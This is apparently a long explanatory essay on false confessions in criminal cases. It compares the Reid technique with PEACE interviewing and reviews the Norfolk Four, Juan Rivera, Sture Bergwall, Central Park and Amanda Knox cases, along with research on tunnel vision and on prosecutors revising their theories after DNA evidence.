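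In another 2016 paper, Appleby and Kassin presented participants with a confession and DNA evidence that excluded the defendant. Participants mostly trusted the DNA, but more of them convicted when the prosecutor offered a theory that explained it away. The prosecutor in Deskovic's case had offered such a theory, attributing the DNA to an imaginary boyfriend. The result fits the story model, since the theory lets a juror believe the confession and still account for the DNA.

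These experiments mostly vary pressure or contrary evidence, and contamination is harder to detect than either. A juror may hear about a gun on the table or a night without sleep, but nobody in the courtroom may know that a detective revealed a detail by asking about a window screen. People also can't rely on how someone confesses to tell whether the confession is true. In 2005 Kassin, Meissner and Rebecca Norwick asked prison inmates to confess to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed. Students and police investigators who judged the recordings did little better than chance overall. The investigators were less accurate than the students but more confident.

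### Sture Bergwall, who confessed to more than thirty murders

Kassin and colleagues report that false confessions played a part in 37 percent of the first 136 cases in the European Registry of Exonerations. By May 2026 the registry had 144 cases, according to *European Exonerations*, and Sweden was among the countries with the most. The best-known Swedish case differs from Deskovic's in almost every respect, but courts used the details of the confessions similarly in both.

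Sture Bergwall, who then called himself Thomas Quick, entered the secure psychiatric hospital at Säter in 1991 after being convicted of robbery. His therapists believed that patients could repress terrible memories and recover them in therapy. Bergwall began to talk about murders he might have committed, starting with that of Johan Asplund, an eleven-year-old who disappeared in 1980. Over the next decade he confessed to more than thirty killings in Scandinavia. He was addicted to benzodiazepines, sedatives that can impair memory, and later said that the confessions brought him attention and a generous supply of the drugs.

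Bergwall confessed without being threatened. He got some of the facts he needed from newspapers, which he read in a Stockholm library while on leave from the hospital, and others from the investigators' questions and visits to the scenes. When he confessed to killing Therese Johannessen, a nine-year-old Norwegian girl, he first said that she was blonde and lived in a neighbourhood of small houses. She had dark hair and lived on an estate of tall apartment blocks. Over many interviews, his account moved closer to the known facts.

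A sceptical detective might have taken those early errors as signs that Bergwall had never been there. Under the theory of repressed memory, however, a traumatised man would recover the memory slowly and sometimes distort it because it was too painful. Wrong answers were therefore as consistent with a real memory as right ones, and hardly anything he said could count against his guilt.

In six trials between 1994 and 2001, Swedish courts made up of professional and lay judges convicted Bergwall of eight murders. No eyewitness or DNA evidence tied him to the killings, and the courts relied heavily on his apparent knowledge of details that only the murderer would know. His lawyers did not seriously contest the charges, because he wanted to be convicted. In the Johannessen case, the court also had fragments that experts identified as a child's burnt bones, found in a forest where Bergwall claimed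 to have left the body. A new analysis in 2010 showed that they were a wood-based material and glue.

Bergwall stopped cooperating with the police in 2001 and came off the drugs. The journalist Hannes Råstam had studied films of the visits to the scenes, which showed a heavily drugged man who seemed not to know where to go. After Råstam asked him about the films in 2008, Bergwall took back all his confessions. Courts granted new trials for all eight murders, and prosecutors dropped the last of the charges in July 2013. Deskovic's clearance depended on a DNA match to another killer, whereas Bergwall was cleared because too little evidence remained to prosecute him once his confessions lost their credibility.

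Göran Lambertz reviewed the verdicts as Chancellor of Justice in 2006 and found nothing seriously wrong with them. He later sat on the Supreme Court and still argued in public that Bergwall was probably guilty.

The government appointed a commission under the political scientist Daniel Tarschys, which reported in 2015. It attributed the convictions to a combination of failures rather than to one person's misconduct. A small, largely unchanged group had worked on the investigations for years. Its members strongly believed in Bergwall's guilt and gave too little attention to evidence against it. The courts were not fully informed of how his accounts had developed. The defence might have informed them, but it had accepted its client's story.

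## From the Reid technique to PEACE: two ways of questioning suspects

Contamination explains how an innocent suspect can describe a crime accurately, but not why he confesses to it. The way police question suspects is part of the reason. The most influential method in the United States is the Reid technique, in which an investigator who thinks a suspect is guilty tries to get him to admit it. Police in England and Wales once used similar tactics, but since the early 1990s they have trained in PEACE, a method that aims to get the suspect's full account and then check it.

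### Deciding who is lying

Until the 1930s, American police often beat confessions out of suspects. In 1936 the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of three Black men in Mississippi who had confessed after being beaten, and police departments moved towards psychological methods. John Reid developed the Reid technique with Fred Inbau in the 1940s, and the company Reid founded still teaches it.

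John E. Reid and Associates' *A Description of The Reid Technique* sets out a procedure in which the investigator first studies the evidence and then interviews the person without accusing them. The investigator starts with small talk, partly to see how the person normally behaves, and then asks what happened. Some further questions, such as what should happen to whoever committed the crime, are meant to draw different answers from truthful people and liars. In theory, a truthful person suggests a harsh punishment, while a liar says that it depends on the circumstances. An innocent person who believes that it depends on the circumstances will therefore give the answer expected of a liar.

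Kassin and colleagues report that answers to these questions do not predict guilt. Across many experiments, ordinary people judge whether someone is lying correctly about 54 percent of the time, and training and experience do not significantly improve their accuracy. Suppose an investigator with that accuracy interviews ten people, one of them guilty, and judges them only by how they behave. On average, about four of the nine innocent people will seem to be lying, and there is only a 54 percent chance that the guilty person will seem to be lying.

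The company fairly objects that such experiments use untrained interviewers and students with little to lose, and that a real investigator also considers the evidence. But the evidence doesn't make a person's manner any more informative, and an investigator who has wrongly decided that someone is lying may also interpret the evidence differently, as the Quest students did.

### From accusation to admission

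If the investigator concludes that the suspect is probably guilty, he moves from an interview to an interrogation. *The Reid Technique of Interviewing and Interrogation for School Administrators* (Buckley, 2012) describes this stage as accusatory and largely a monologue. The investigator tells the suspect, alone in a private room, that the investigation shows he did it. The investigator then offers excuses for the crime, cuts off denials and answers objections. When the suspect becomes quiet and passive, the investigator asks a question with two answers, both of them admissions, such as whether he planned the crime or acted on impulse. The investigator then asks for the details and turns them into a written or recorded statement.

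Being alone with an accuser makes people want to escape, and the pressure grows with time. Most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours, but in a set of proven false confessions where the length was known, the average was 16.3 hours. Innocence may partly explain the length, since an innocent person has more reason to keep denying. Innocent people are also less likely to protect themselves. In an experiment with a mock theft, 81 percent of innocent participants gave up their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36 percent of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

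When interrogators block denials, many innocent suspects have nothing else to offer. John E. Reid and Associates (2023) quote their manual's claim that innocent suspects usually won't let an interrogator stop their denials, and protest more strongly as the interrogation goes on. To an interrogator who believes this, a shy or exhausted person who stops protesting will look guilty. The interrogator's expectations can make this worse. In a 2003 experiment, participants who expected a suspect to be guilty questioned him more aggressively, which made him sound defensive. People who later heard the recordings judged such suspects guilty even when they were innocent.

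Minimisation, or offering a suspect excuses, makes the consequences of confessing seem less serious. An interrogator might tell a suspected thief that nobody could support a family on such low pay. The Reid manual allows him to play down the moral blame but forbids him to suggest a lighter punishment. Listeners tend to infer a lighter punishment anyway. In 1991 Saul Kassin and Karlyn McNall gave people different versions of a real murder interrogation. Those who read one in which the detective blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence than those whose version had no such remarks, much as if he had promised one. In Wisconsin, Brendan Dassey, whose murder conviction remains disputed, asked soon after agreeing to confess whether he would be back at school in time for a project.

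American police may also lie about the evidence. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a confession that officers had obtained partly by falsely saying that the suspect's accomplice had confessed. Such a lie can make denial seem pointless, or make an innocent person doubt his memory. Seventeen-year-old Marty Tankleff found his parents fatally injured at their home in New York. After several hours of accusations, a detective told him that his father had woken in hospital and named him as the attacker. His father had never regained consciousness. Tankleff confessed, and it took him 18 years to clear his name.

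### Giving in and coming to believe it

Psychologists distinguish three types of false confession. Some people confess voluntarily, without police pressure, often to protect the real culprit or, like Bergwall, partly for attention.

In a compliant false confession, a suspect who knows he is innocent gives in to end the questioning or gain some benefit. He may expect the mistake to be discovered later. Jeffrey Deskovic said that he gave the police the answers they were after because he was frightened, and that he had expected things to turn out "O.K. in the end." The five teenagers who confessed to an attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park in 1989 each played down their own part and expected to go home afterwards. They took back their confessions at once, but juries convicted them.

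In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe, at least for a while, that he did it. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother dead in Connecticut in 1973. Police told him that he had failed a polygraph and that the machine couldn't be wrong. He first said that the test was giving him doubts. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," and then described cutting her throat with a razor. Reilly was reasoning from the evidence the police gave him, and on that evidence his conclusion was not absurd. Once he accepted it, he formed a memory to match. Such beliefs usually fade, but two of the defendants in the Beatrice case in Nebraska still had vivid memories of the murder twenty years later, after DNA had cleared them.

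Some people are easier to push into either kind. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson reviewed 34 wrongful convictions, based mainly on confessions, that British courts had overturned. In 24 of them, the main problem was the suspect's psychological vulnerability, most often a tendency to accept suggestions or go along with demands.

### How England and Wales changed

In April 1972 someone killed Maxwell Confait in his London lodgings, and the building was set on fire. Three boys between 14 and 18 confessed to the arson, and two of them also confessed to the killing. Courts convicted them on those confessions, and the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions three years later. A public inquiry and a royal commission followed, and Parliament then passed the Police and Criminal Evidence Act of 1984, which took effect in 1986. Under the act and its codes, suspects in custody must have eight hours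 of continuous rest in any 24. Children and vulnerable adults must have an "appropriate adult" with them, who advises them and monitors whether the interview is fair. Police must also record their interviews.

The act changed the conditions of questioning, but officers still wanted confessions, and a British manual published in 1987 adapted the Reid technique. The problem became hard to ignore when the Court of Appeal freed the Guildford Four in 1989 and the Birmingham Six in 1991. Both groups had gone to prison for the 1974 terrorist pub bombings, largely because of confessions. Police had questioned all ten before the new act, so the cases did not show that its safeguards had failed, but they showed how much damage a confession could do once everyone believed it. In 1992 police chiefs introduced national training in PEACE, which officers, psychologists and lawyers had designed together.

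### The five stages of PEACE

PEACE stands for Preparation and planning, Engage and explain, Account, Closure, and Evaluate. In the invented bakery theft, the police know that a neighbour saw the bookkeeper at the back door on Sunday evening, and that she paid her lender in cash on Monday. While preparing, the officers list what they know, how an innocent person might explain it, and what they still need to find out. They begin the interview by putting her at ease and telling her what it is for and how it will work.

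For the account, they ask her to describe her whole weekend and let her talk without interruption. They go back over what she said for more detail, then ask about subjects she left out, such as her debts, still without mentioning the neighbour. They wait until then to tell her what they know and ask her to explain anything that doesn't fit. To close, they summarise her account, let her correct it and tell her what will happen next. Afterwards they evaluate what she said against the other evidence and review how well they conducted the interview.

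The order matters because someone who knows the evidence can shape a story around it. If the officers open with the sighting, a guilty bookkeeper can say she came back for her phone. If they hold it back, she may say she was at home all evening, which the neighbour contradicts. An innocent bookkeeper will probably mention the phone unprompted, and her explanation is then more credible because she didn't know there was a sighting to explain. Open questions also help if she confesses, because officers who have never mentioned the safe's combination can test her confession by seeing whether she knows it.

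The method can still go wrong. An innocent person may forget a short visit or hide it out of embarrassment, and a careful thief may admit the visit. PEACE does not require officers to accept whatever they hear. Its founding principles allow them to question suspects persistently and to keep asking questions after a suspect has chosen to stay silent.

### Confessions in the laboratory

Researchers rarely know who is guilty in a real interrogation, but they can design an experiment so that they do. In 1996 Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type letters that another person read aloud, and warned them that the computer would crash if they touched a certain key. It crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused the student, who was always innocent, of pressing the key. Without a witness, 48 percent signed a confession. When the person reading the letters, who was working with the researchers,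 claimed to have seen the student press the key, 94 percent signed. Some came to believe they had pressed it.

The students had reason to doubt themselves, since anyone might brush a key without noticing, and crashing a computer is far less serious than murder. Later experiments made it harder for participants to honestly doubt their innocence. In 2009 Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade showed participants doctored video of themselves taking money from the bank in a gambling game. All of them confessed, and most believed they had taken the money.

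Melissa Russano and her colleagues (2005) compared how often guilty and innocent people confessed. Students solved problems beside a partner who was working with the researchers. In some sessions, the partner asked for help on a problem that each of them had to solve alone, and students who gave it were guilty of cheating. The experimenter then accused every student of cheating, using minimisation, an offer of leniency, both or neither. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a confession, which is the guilty students' confession rate divided by the innocent students' rate.

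| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Offer of leniency | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

An interrogator who used both tactics would get almost twice as many true confessions as one who used neither, which helps explain why police value the tactics. But if half the suspects were innocent, one in three confessions obtained with both tactics would be false, compared with about one in nine obtained with neither.

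The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of research, has pooled such studies twice. In *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2012) analysed real interrogations separately from experiments, because researchers studying real cases can count confessions but usually can't tell which are true. In an update of that review, Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) combined 29 experiments, most of them with American college students.

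The review found that accusatorial methods multiplied the odds of a false confession by 4.4 compared with information-gathering methods such as PEACE. If 10 percent of innocent people confessed under information-gathering, about 33 percent would confess under accusation. The true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.8 and 11, because only seven studies made the comparison directly. Accusation also seemed to produce fewer true confessions, but the difference was not statistically significant and the reviewers rated their certainty about it as low. The safer conclusion is that information-gathering reduces false confessions, with no sign that it also reduces true ones.

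Field evidence is more limited. Recordings of English interviews made after the reform contain less confrontation and more information-seeking, so officers did change how they question suspects, but the recordings don't show how many false confessions this prevented. In the United States, the Intelligence Science Board (2006), which advised the intelligence agencies, found that nobody had ever validated the effectiveness of the standard interrogation techniques.

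### The company's reply

John E. Reid and Associates maintain that false confessions come from misuse of their technique. Their rules forbid threats, promises of leniency and excessively long interrogations. They also advise investigators to reconsider, and most likely stop, if a suspect still firmly denies the crime after three or four hours. In their reply to a draft of the review by Kassin and colleagues, they cite J. Pete Blair's study of the first 110 American DNA exonerations. Blair found no false confession from a cognitively normal person without some coercive tactic, such as violence, an explicit promise or extremely long questioning.

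Blair's finding makes it likely that the worst abuses account for many known cases. It is weaker evidence about the permitted tactics, since researchers seldom have a full recording of what happened. It also excludes people with cognitive impairments, who are among those most likely to confess falsely. In Tankleff's case, the decisive tactic was a lie that American law allowed. In experiments that test minimisation and false evidence without threats or long detention, both tactics still produce more false confessions, though the stakes are much lower.

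The company has a stronger objection to one of those experiments, in which some innocent students signed a statement that they had cheated after they were told that a hidden camera had filmed them. The company points out that the students expected the film to clear them, so they had no reason to worry about signing. But a real suspect can reason the same way, as Deskovic's explanation suggests.

In *The truth about the research social psychologists use*, the company argues that surveys of actual police practice deserve more weight and that courts accept the vast majority of confessions. But courts also accepted the false confessions in Garrett's studies.

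John E. Reid and Associates and its critics agree that interrogators must withhold important details to avoid contaminating a confession. The company's *Confession Contamination* (2013) stresses this rule, yet nearly all the false confessions that Garrett studied contained such details. His findings can't show how often Reid-trained investigators break the rule, because some of the officers involved may never have had the training, but they suggest that a written rule is weak protection. An investigator who has to convince a suspect that the evidence is overwhelming is constantly tempted to mention some of it, and James Trainum and his colleagues gave away details in this way.

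The company has changed its position on lying to suspects. In *Deception*, an extract from the manual, Inbau, Reid and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that many of its techniques "involve duplicity and pretense". In a later policy, the company tells investigators not to lie about evidence to suspects who can't remember the time of the crime, to immature young people or to those with mental impairments. It also recommends generally avoiding false claims about conclusive evidence, citing recent court decisions and laws. A competing firm, Wicklander-Zulawski, stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, partly because of the risk of false confessions.

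### New limits on deception

In much of the world, police may not invent evidence to get a confession. The Méndez Principles, which an international group of experts published in 2021, go further and ask states to replace accusatorial questioning with interviews based on rapport and legal safeguards. They are named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations investigator on torture, and are not legally binding.

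American limits on police deception mostly protect children. In 2021 Illinois became the first state to ban police from lying to suspects under 18. Its courts must presume that a minor's confession is inadmissible if police obtained it through false claims about evidence or unauthorised promises of leniency, but prosecutors can rebut that presumption, according to the ABA Journal's *Illinois bans practice of lying to minors during police interrogations*. Oregon passed a similar law the same week, according to the Innocence Project's *Oregon Deception Bill is Signed into Law* (2021). California and several other states have since followed.

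More recent laws also protect people who are not suspects. In October 2025 California barred officers from deceiving the relatives of people whom police have killed or seriously injured, as Davis Vanguard's *Governor Newsom Signs Bill to Protect Grieving Families from Police Deception* (2025) reports. An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 gives crime victims the same protection, according to WMOK's *The New Illinois Laws*. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2596*, introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would extend the presumption against confessions obtained by deception to adult suspects in felony cases. *Frazier v. Cupp* remains the federal rule, so in most American states a detective may still falsely tell an adult suspect that his fingerprints were at the scene.

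## The Norfolk Four and Juan Rivera: guilt theories revised to survive DNA evidence

A DNA test lets police and prosecutors check a confession against evidence that no interrogator has influenced. If the DNA contradicts the confession, investigators and prosecutors can abandon the confession or change their account of the crime to fit both. Jeffrey Deskovic's prosecutor changed his account by suggesting that the DNA came from a boyfriend of the victim. In Norfolk, Virginia, investigators revised their account repeatedly, and the number of alleged killers grew from one to eight.

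### Norfolk: from one attacker to eight

Someone raped and stabbed eighteen-year-old Michelle Bosko in her Norfolk apartment in July 1997. Her husband, a sailor, came home from sea and found her body. The federal judge John Gibney later set out the investigation almost hour by hour in *Williams v. Brown* (2016). Within about an hour, a friend had told detectives that a neighbour, the sailor Danial Williams, kept knocking on Bosko's door when her husband was away. By shortly after eight that evening, Williams was in an interrogation room.

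Williams passed a polygraph test, but a detective told him he had failed. Around dawn he confessed, saying he had hit Bosko with his fist and a shoe. The autopsy that morning contradicted this, so a detective told him the shoe hadn't killed her and mimed a stabbing. Williams then said he had stabbed her. His wife had told police that he was in bed with her on the night of the murder.

The police thought Williams had acted alone, and nothing at the scene suggested otherwise. He had said he did not ejaculate, but if there was only one attacker, the semen had to be his. In December the laboratory reported that it was not. Prosecutors did not tell his lawyers for more than four months.

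Detectives turned to Joseph Dick, a sailor who had shared the Williamses' apartment. Dick said he had been aboard his ship, and his supervisor later testified that Dick was on duty there that night. After almost four hours of questioning, Dick said he had watched Williams rape Bosko. Within two more hours, he said he had raped her too and helped to stab her. After DNA tests excluded Dick, a jail informant got a first name from him, which led police to another sailor, Eric Wilson, who also confessed.

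After DNA evidence excluded Wilson, Dick told detectives that six men had taken part, one of them called George. Nobody could find George, but a woman mentioned that Williams had a friend named Derek Tice. Dick identified a photograph of Tice as George. Tice confessed and named Geoffrey Farris and Richard Pauley, and later John Danser. Farris, Pauley and Danser never confessed.

| Men accused | Whose DNA the theory predicted | Result | Next change |
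|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Williams | No match, December 1997 | Add Dick |
| Williams, Dick | Dick | No match, March 1998 | Add Wilson |
| The same and Wilson | Wilson | No match, June 1998 | Add Tice, Farris and Pauley |
| Six men | Tice, Farris or Pauley | No match, August 1998 | Add Danser |
| Seven men | Danser | No match, February 1999 | None before Ballard |

Work and bank records confirmed that Danser had been about 290 miles away. By November 1998, police had motel records supporting his alibi. Yet in January 1999, when Williams pleaded guilty to avoid the death penalty, his plea agreement named Danser as one of the attackers.

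In February 1999 the police received a letter in which a prisoner, Omar Ballard, boasted of killing Bosko. His DNA matched the DNA from the crime scene. He told detectives that he had acted alone and had never spoken to Williams. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *The Crime and Investigation*, his description fit the known facts of the scene, although nearly two years had passed since the killing.

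Ballard was not one of the men in the seven-man theory, and his account contradicted it, but prosecutors added him as the eighth man. At Wilson's trial, Dick testified that Bosko had refused to let the group in, and that Ballard then met them in the parking lot and led them back to her apartment. In March 2000, Ballard gave a similar account after meeting alone with the detective Robert Glenn Ford. He later testified that Ford had told him the story and made clear that repeating it was his only way to escape execution. Ford denied making such a deal.

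Dick's lawyer recalled one fact in the prosecution's favour. In April 1998, almost a year before anyone suspected Ballard, who is Black, Dick had said that an unknown Black man joined the group in the parking lot. But Dick had by then changed his story repeatedly, and someone who offers enough versions will probably get something right. That same day he also described the attackers carrying the body through the apartment, which the scene contradicted. Ford did not believe him at the time.

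Each added man also made the theory fit the scene less well. The three fatal wounds were close together and almost equally deep, which is hard to explain if several men took turns with a knife. The hallway to the bedroom was only 34 inches wide, yet papers balanced on shelves along it were undisturbed. The blood around the body was not smeared. The original theory of a lone attacker fit all of this evidence and was wrong only about his identity.

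Courts still convicted the four men who had confessed. A judge refused to let Williams withdraw his guilty plea after the DNA matched Ballard, and sentenced him to life without parole. Dick pleaded guilty and received the same sentence. A jury acquitted Wilson of murder but convicted him of rape, and two successive juries convicted Tice of both crimes. Virginia's governor freed Williams, Dick and Tice in 2009 with conditional pardons that left their convictions in place. By then Wilson had served his sentence. Prosecutors dropped the case against Tice in 2011, and Gibney found Williams and Dick innocent in 2016. "No sane human being could find them guilty," he wrote, according to the Associated Press (2016). All four received absolute pardons in March 2017.

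### Tunnel vision and escalating commitment

Tunnel vision means concentrating on one suspect and interpreting all later evidence as if that suspect were guilty. In Norfolk it began on the first evening and kept the police from pursuing a better suspect, Ballard. About two weeks before the murder, he had attacked a woman with a baseball bat at the same apartment complex, then hidden in Bosko's apartment from an angry crowd. Within weeks of the murder, he raped a girl about a mile away, but by then the police had a confession from Williams.

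In *Prime Suspect* (2009), Barbara O'Brien had participants read a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect partway through. Those who named one remembered more of the facts against that person, interpreted ambiguous evidence as more incriminating and preferred further inquiries aimed at the same person. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on the research, reports that practically everyone named the obvious suspect at the halfway point and still tended to suspect him after the file introduced someone else against whom the evidence was stronger.

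In a second experiment, O'Brien found that asking participants to list reasons why their suspect might be innocent reduced the bias, but asking them to name other possible suspects did not. The Norfolk detectives named six more suspects, all as Williams's accomplices, so the search gave them no reason to doubt his guilt.

Police experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. FIU News describes an experiment in which experienced officers read about a crime and then assessed further evidence. The more strongly they initially believed the suspect was guilty, the more they trusted an informant and the more closely they thought the suspect's handwriting matched a sample from the scene. Holyoak and Simon found the same kind of coherence shifts in students.

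In *The "Elasticity" of Criminal Evidence* (2008), Karl Ask, Anna Rebelius and Pär Anders Granhag asked more than a hundred Swedish police trainees to judge evidence that either supported or contradicted a suspect's guilt. The trainees rated the evidence as less reliable when it contradicted guilt. The difference was larger for a witness than for a DNA test, probably because reasons to doubt a witness are easier to find. This fits the Norfolk case, where the detectives accepted every laboratory result and changed the list of attackers instead.

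People also find it hard to abandon a failing course of action they chose themselves, which psychologists call escalating commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had 240 business students act as managers and divide research money between two divisions of a company. Some learned that the division they had picked was doing badly, and they gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who learned that someone else had picked the failing division gave it about $9 million.

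In Norfolk, each arrest made a mistake harder to admit. If the police had dropped Williams in December 1997, they would have had one false confession to explain. A year later they would have had to explain four, as well as the jailing of three men who had never confessed. Ford had another reason not to admit a mistake, because the department had once demoted him for obtaining false confessions. Gibney thought it fair to ask whether Ford had steered the case to protect himself. (A jury later convicted Ford of extortion in unrelated cases.) But Ford's motives do not explain why prosecutors, judges and three juries accepted the theory after Ballard's DNA matched.

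Keith Findley and Michael Scott looked for institutional causes of tunnel vision in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (2006). Police are under pressure to solve cases quickly. Prosecutors rely on police files that may already leave out other suspects, and they seldom learn that someone they convicted was innocent. Defence lawyers often have little money to investigate, and may assume that a client who has confessed is guilty. Appeal courts then defer to the verdict. Williams's lawyers told him that he had no chance at trial, and he pleaded guilty while still insisting to them that he was innocent. A court could easily mistake his plea for independent evidence that the police theory was right.

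In an abstract reproduced in the American Judges Association's *Confirmation Bias & More* (2019), Kim Rossmo and Joycelyn Pollock compare wrongful convictions with transport accidents, which usually have several causes. Investigators try to find all the causes of an air crash, but the criminal justice system typically makes little effort to find all the causes of a wrongful conviction. *Crime Fictions* (2026), by the sociologist Nicole Gonzalez Van Cleve, puts more weight on racism as a reason why institutions accept false accounts of crimes. Racism cannot be the whole explanation in Norfolk, where the Registry lists Williams as white, but it matters more in other cases.

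### Juan Rivera's third trial

Eleven-year-old Holly Staker was babysitting in Waukegan, Illinois, in August 1992 when someone broke in, raped her and stabbed her to death. Juan Rivera, who had an IQ of 79, signed two confessions after several days of questioning. In the first, Holly was wearing a nightgown. One of the officers then asked him whether she hadn't been wearing a multi-coloured shirt, and in the second confession she was wearing one. Juries convicted him in 1993 and again, after a successful appeal, in 1998.

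At the first two trials, prosecutors argued that Rivera alone had raped and killed the victim, so the semen should have been his. In 2005 a DNA test showed that it came from another man. A judge threw out the conviction, but prosecutors tried Rivera a third time in 2009. In *People v. Rivera*, Justice Hutchinson (2011) describes the two explanations they offered for the test result.

The first version was that sperm from another case might have contaminated the swab. If it had, there should have been signs of a mix-up, but the analysts found none. The girl's cells and the sperm had decayed to a similar degree, so any mix-up would have had to happen early.

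Prosecutors also suggested that the semen came from an earlier encounter with someone else, which would have been another crime because Holly was too young to consent. They had no evidence of such a person and relied mainly on testimony by her twin sister, including an account of a boy who had molested both girls three years earlier. If the encounter had happened days before the murder, the sperm should have dissipated, and some semen would probably have drained onto her underwear. But there was none on her underwear, and the analyst Alan Keel testified that the amount of sperm indicated it was deposited shortly before she died.

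The jury convicted Rivera anyway. Hutchinson and two other judges reversed the verdict in December 2011. They rejected the defence's claim that DNA always outweighs other evidence, since a guilty man may leave no DNA. But to convict, the jurors had to believe that an unknown man had sexual contact with the girl shortly before Rivera raped and killed her, and that Rivera left no physical trace while the other man's sperm remained. The judges held that no rational jury could be sure of this. They also found too little support for the confession. The prosecution conceded that newspapers had published 15 of the 54 facts in Rivera's statements, and the officers' leading questions could explain others. *Appeals Court Tosses Conviction In Controversial ’92 Murder Case* (Mills and Dizikes, 2011) reported that the ruling barred a fourth trial.

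### An unnamed man explains the DNA

When DNA testing shows that the semen in a rape case is not the defendant's, prosecutors have often argued that it came either from an accomplice who has not been caught or from a recent sexual partner of the victim who had nothing to do with the crime. Defence lawyers mockingly call this other man the "unindicted co-ejaculator".

He is sometimes real. Some rapes do have several attackers, and many adult victims have partners. How far such an explanation can rescue a case depends on how probable it was before the test. Suppose the other evidence makes guilt 90 percent likely, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the defendant is innocent, someone else's semen is just what the police should find. If he is guilty, they will find it only if another man left semen and the defendant didn't. The probabilities here are invented:

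- a victim who lived with a partner, 40 percent: 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, so guilt is still 78 percent likely
- a child with no known contact of this kind, 2 percent: 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, so guilt is 15 percent likely

If the partner is named, the police can ask him for a sample. If his DNA matches the crime-scene evidence, the defendant's exclusion as its source is no longer evidence of innocence. An unnamed partner can't be tested, which is convenient for a prosecutor but gives a jury less reason to believe he exists.

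Accomplices raise a different problem, because each should have left traces. Suppose a man who takes part in such an attack has an even chance of leaving no detectable DNA. The probability that four sailors would all leave none is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 16. For seven men it is 1 in 128. If Ballard acted alone, we would expect to find none of their DNA. These figures would be too low if a poor sample had hidden several men's DNA at once, but the Norfolk samples were good enough to identify Ballard.

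### Central Park and Perugia

The five Black and Latino teenagers who confessed to the 1989 attack on a jogger in Central Park had been among a larger group in the park that night, some of whom assaulted other people. Before their trials, DNA tests showed that the semen did not come from any of them. Prosecutors told the jurors that one more attacker had escaped. If that was true, the missing man would be connected with the group.

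In 2002 Matias Reyes, a convicted murderer and serial rapist, said he had attacked the jogger alone. His DNA matched, and nothing linked him to the five. The Manhattan district attorney's office re-examined the confessions and found that they differed from one another on almost every important point. A judge vacated the convictions that December.

The New York police then commissioned a panel led by the lawyer Michael Armstrong. In its January 2003 report, the panel argued that the five had most likely attacked the jogger anyway, and that Reyes either joined them at the end or came upon her after they had left. The panel was right that Reyes's guilt did not logically exclude theirs. But its account held whether Reyes acted with the group or alone, so hardly any discovery about him could have counted against it. Roach calls the refusal to accept that exonerated people are innocent "innocence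 denial", and gives Donald Trump's statements about the five as an example.

In the Amanda Knox case, investigators replaced an alleged attacker instead of adding one. Knox was an American student in Perugia, Italy, whose flatmate Meredith Kercher was killed in November 2007. During a night of questioning, Knox signed statements that placed Patrick Lumumba, the owner of the bar where she worked, at the scene. Police arrested Lumumba, Knox and her boyfriend, Raffaele Sollecito. But witnesses had seen Lumumba at his bar, and a bloody print and DNA from the bedroom belonged to another man, Rudy Guede. Police released Lumumba, and prosecutors put Guede in his place and continued to accuse Knox and Sollecito.

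Replacing a suspect can be reasonable, and the courts that convicted Guede concluded that he hadn't acted alone. But Knox's statement had placed both her and Lumumba at the scene, so when it proved wrong about him, it should also have counted for less against her. Courts convicted Knox and Sollecito in 2009, acquitted them in 2011 and convicted them again in 2014, before Italy's highest court definitively acquitted both in 2015. Knox's separate conviction for falsely accusing Lumumba stands.

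### When it is reasonable to revise a theory

Investigators have to revise their theories because their first version of events is often wrong in some way. Astronomers faced a similar problem in the 1840s, when they found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet, and calculated where it should be. Observers found Neptune near that position in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit without it.

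The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a revision to a theory progressive if it predicts something new and some of its predictions come true, and degenerating if it only repairs the theory after each failure. His distinction suggests asking whether a revised theory of a crime predicts something that the old one did not, and whether that prediction could turn out to be false.

The first revision in Norfolk passed this test. If Williams had an accomplice, the semen might be the accomplice's, and the laboratory could check whether it was Dick's. It was not Dick's, so the prediction failed. That failure should have counted against Williams's guilt too, because the police had no reason to believe in an accomplice except that Williams's DNA did not match the semen. They treated it as evidence only that they had the wrong accomplice. The test should therefore also require investigators to write down,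 before the result arrives, what they will give up if the prediction fails.

The final Norfolk theory, that four sailors attacked Bosko with Ballard and left no trace, predicted nothing new about the sailors. The prosecution's theories at Rivera's third trial had implications that analysts could check, and the results counted against those theories. By contrast, the theory that the unknown man had killed Holly Staker suggested that his DNA might turn up at another violent crime. In 2014 it did, on a piece of wood from a fatal beating in 2000. The lack of a match would have shown little, since he might have died or stopped offending, but the match is hard to explain if he was just her acquaintance.

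Some revisions let a guilt theory fit any result. Roach (2025), in *Racism and Prejudice*, recounts how Alphonse Bertillon, a French police expert, attributed a treasonous document to the Jewish army officer Alfred Dreyfus in the 1890s. The handwriting did not match well, so Bertillon claimed that Dreyfus had disguised it. When shown a sample of the real spy's handwriting, he said that it matched the document. When told that the sample dated from after Dreyfus's imprisonment, he answered that the Jews must have trained someone to imitate Dreyfus's writing. Roach notes that racism can make an implausible story seem coherent. In this case, it led Bertillon to a conspiracy theory that could explain any match to another man's handwriting.

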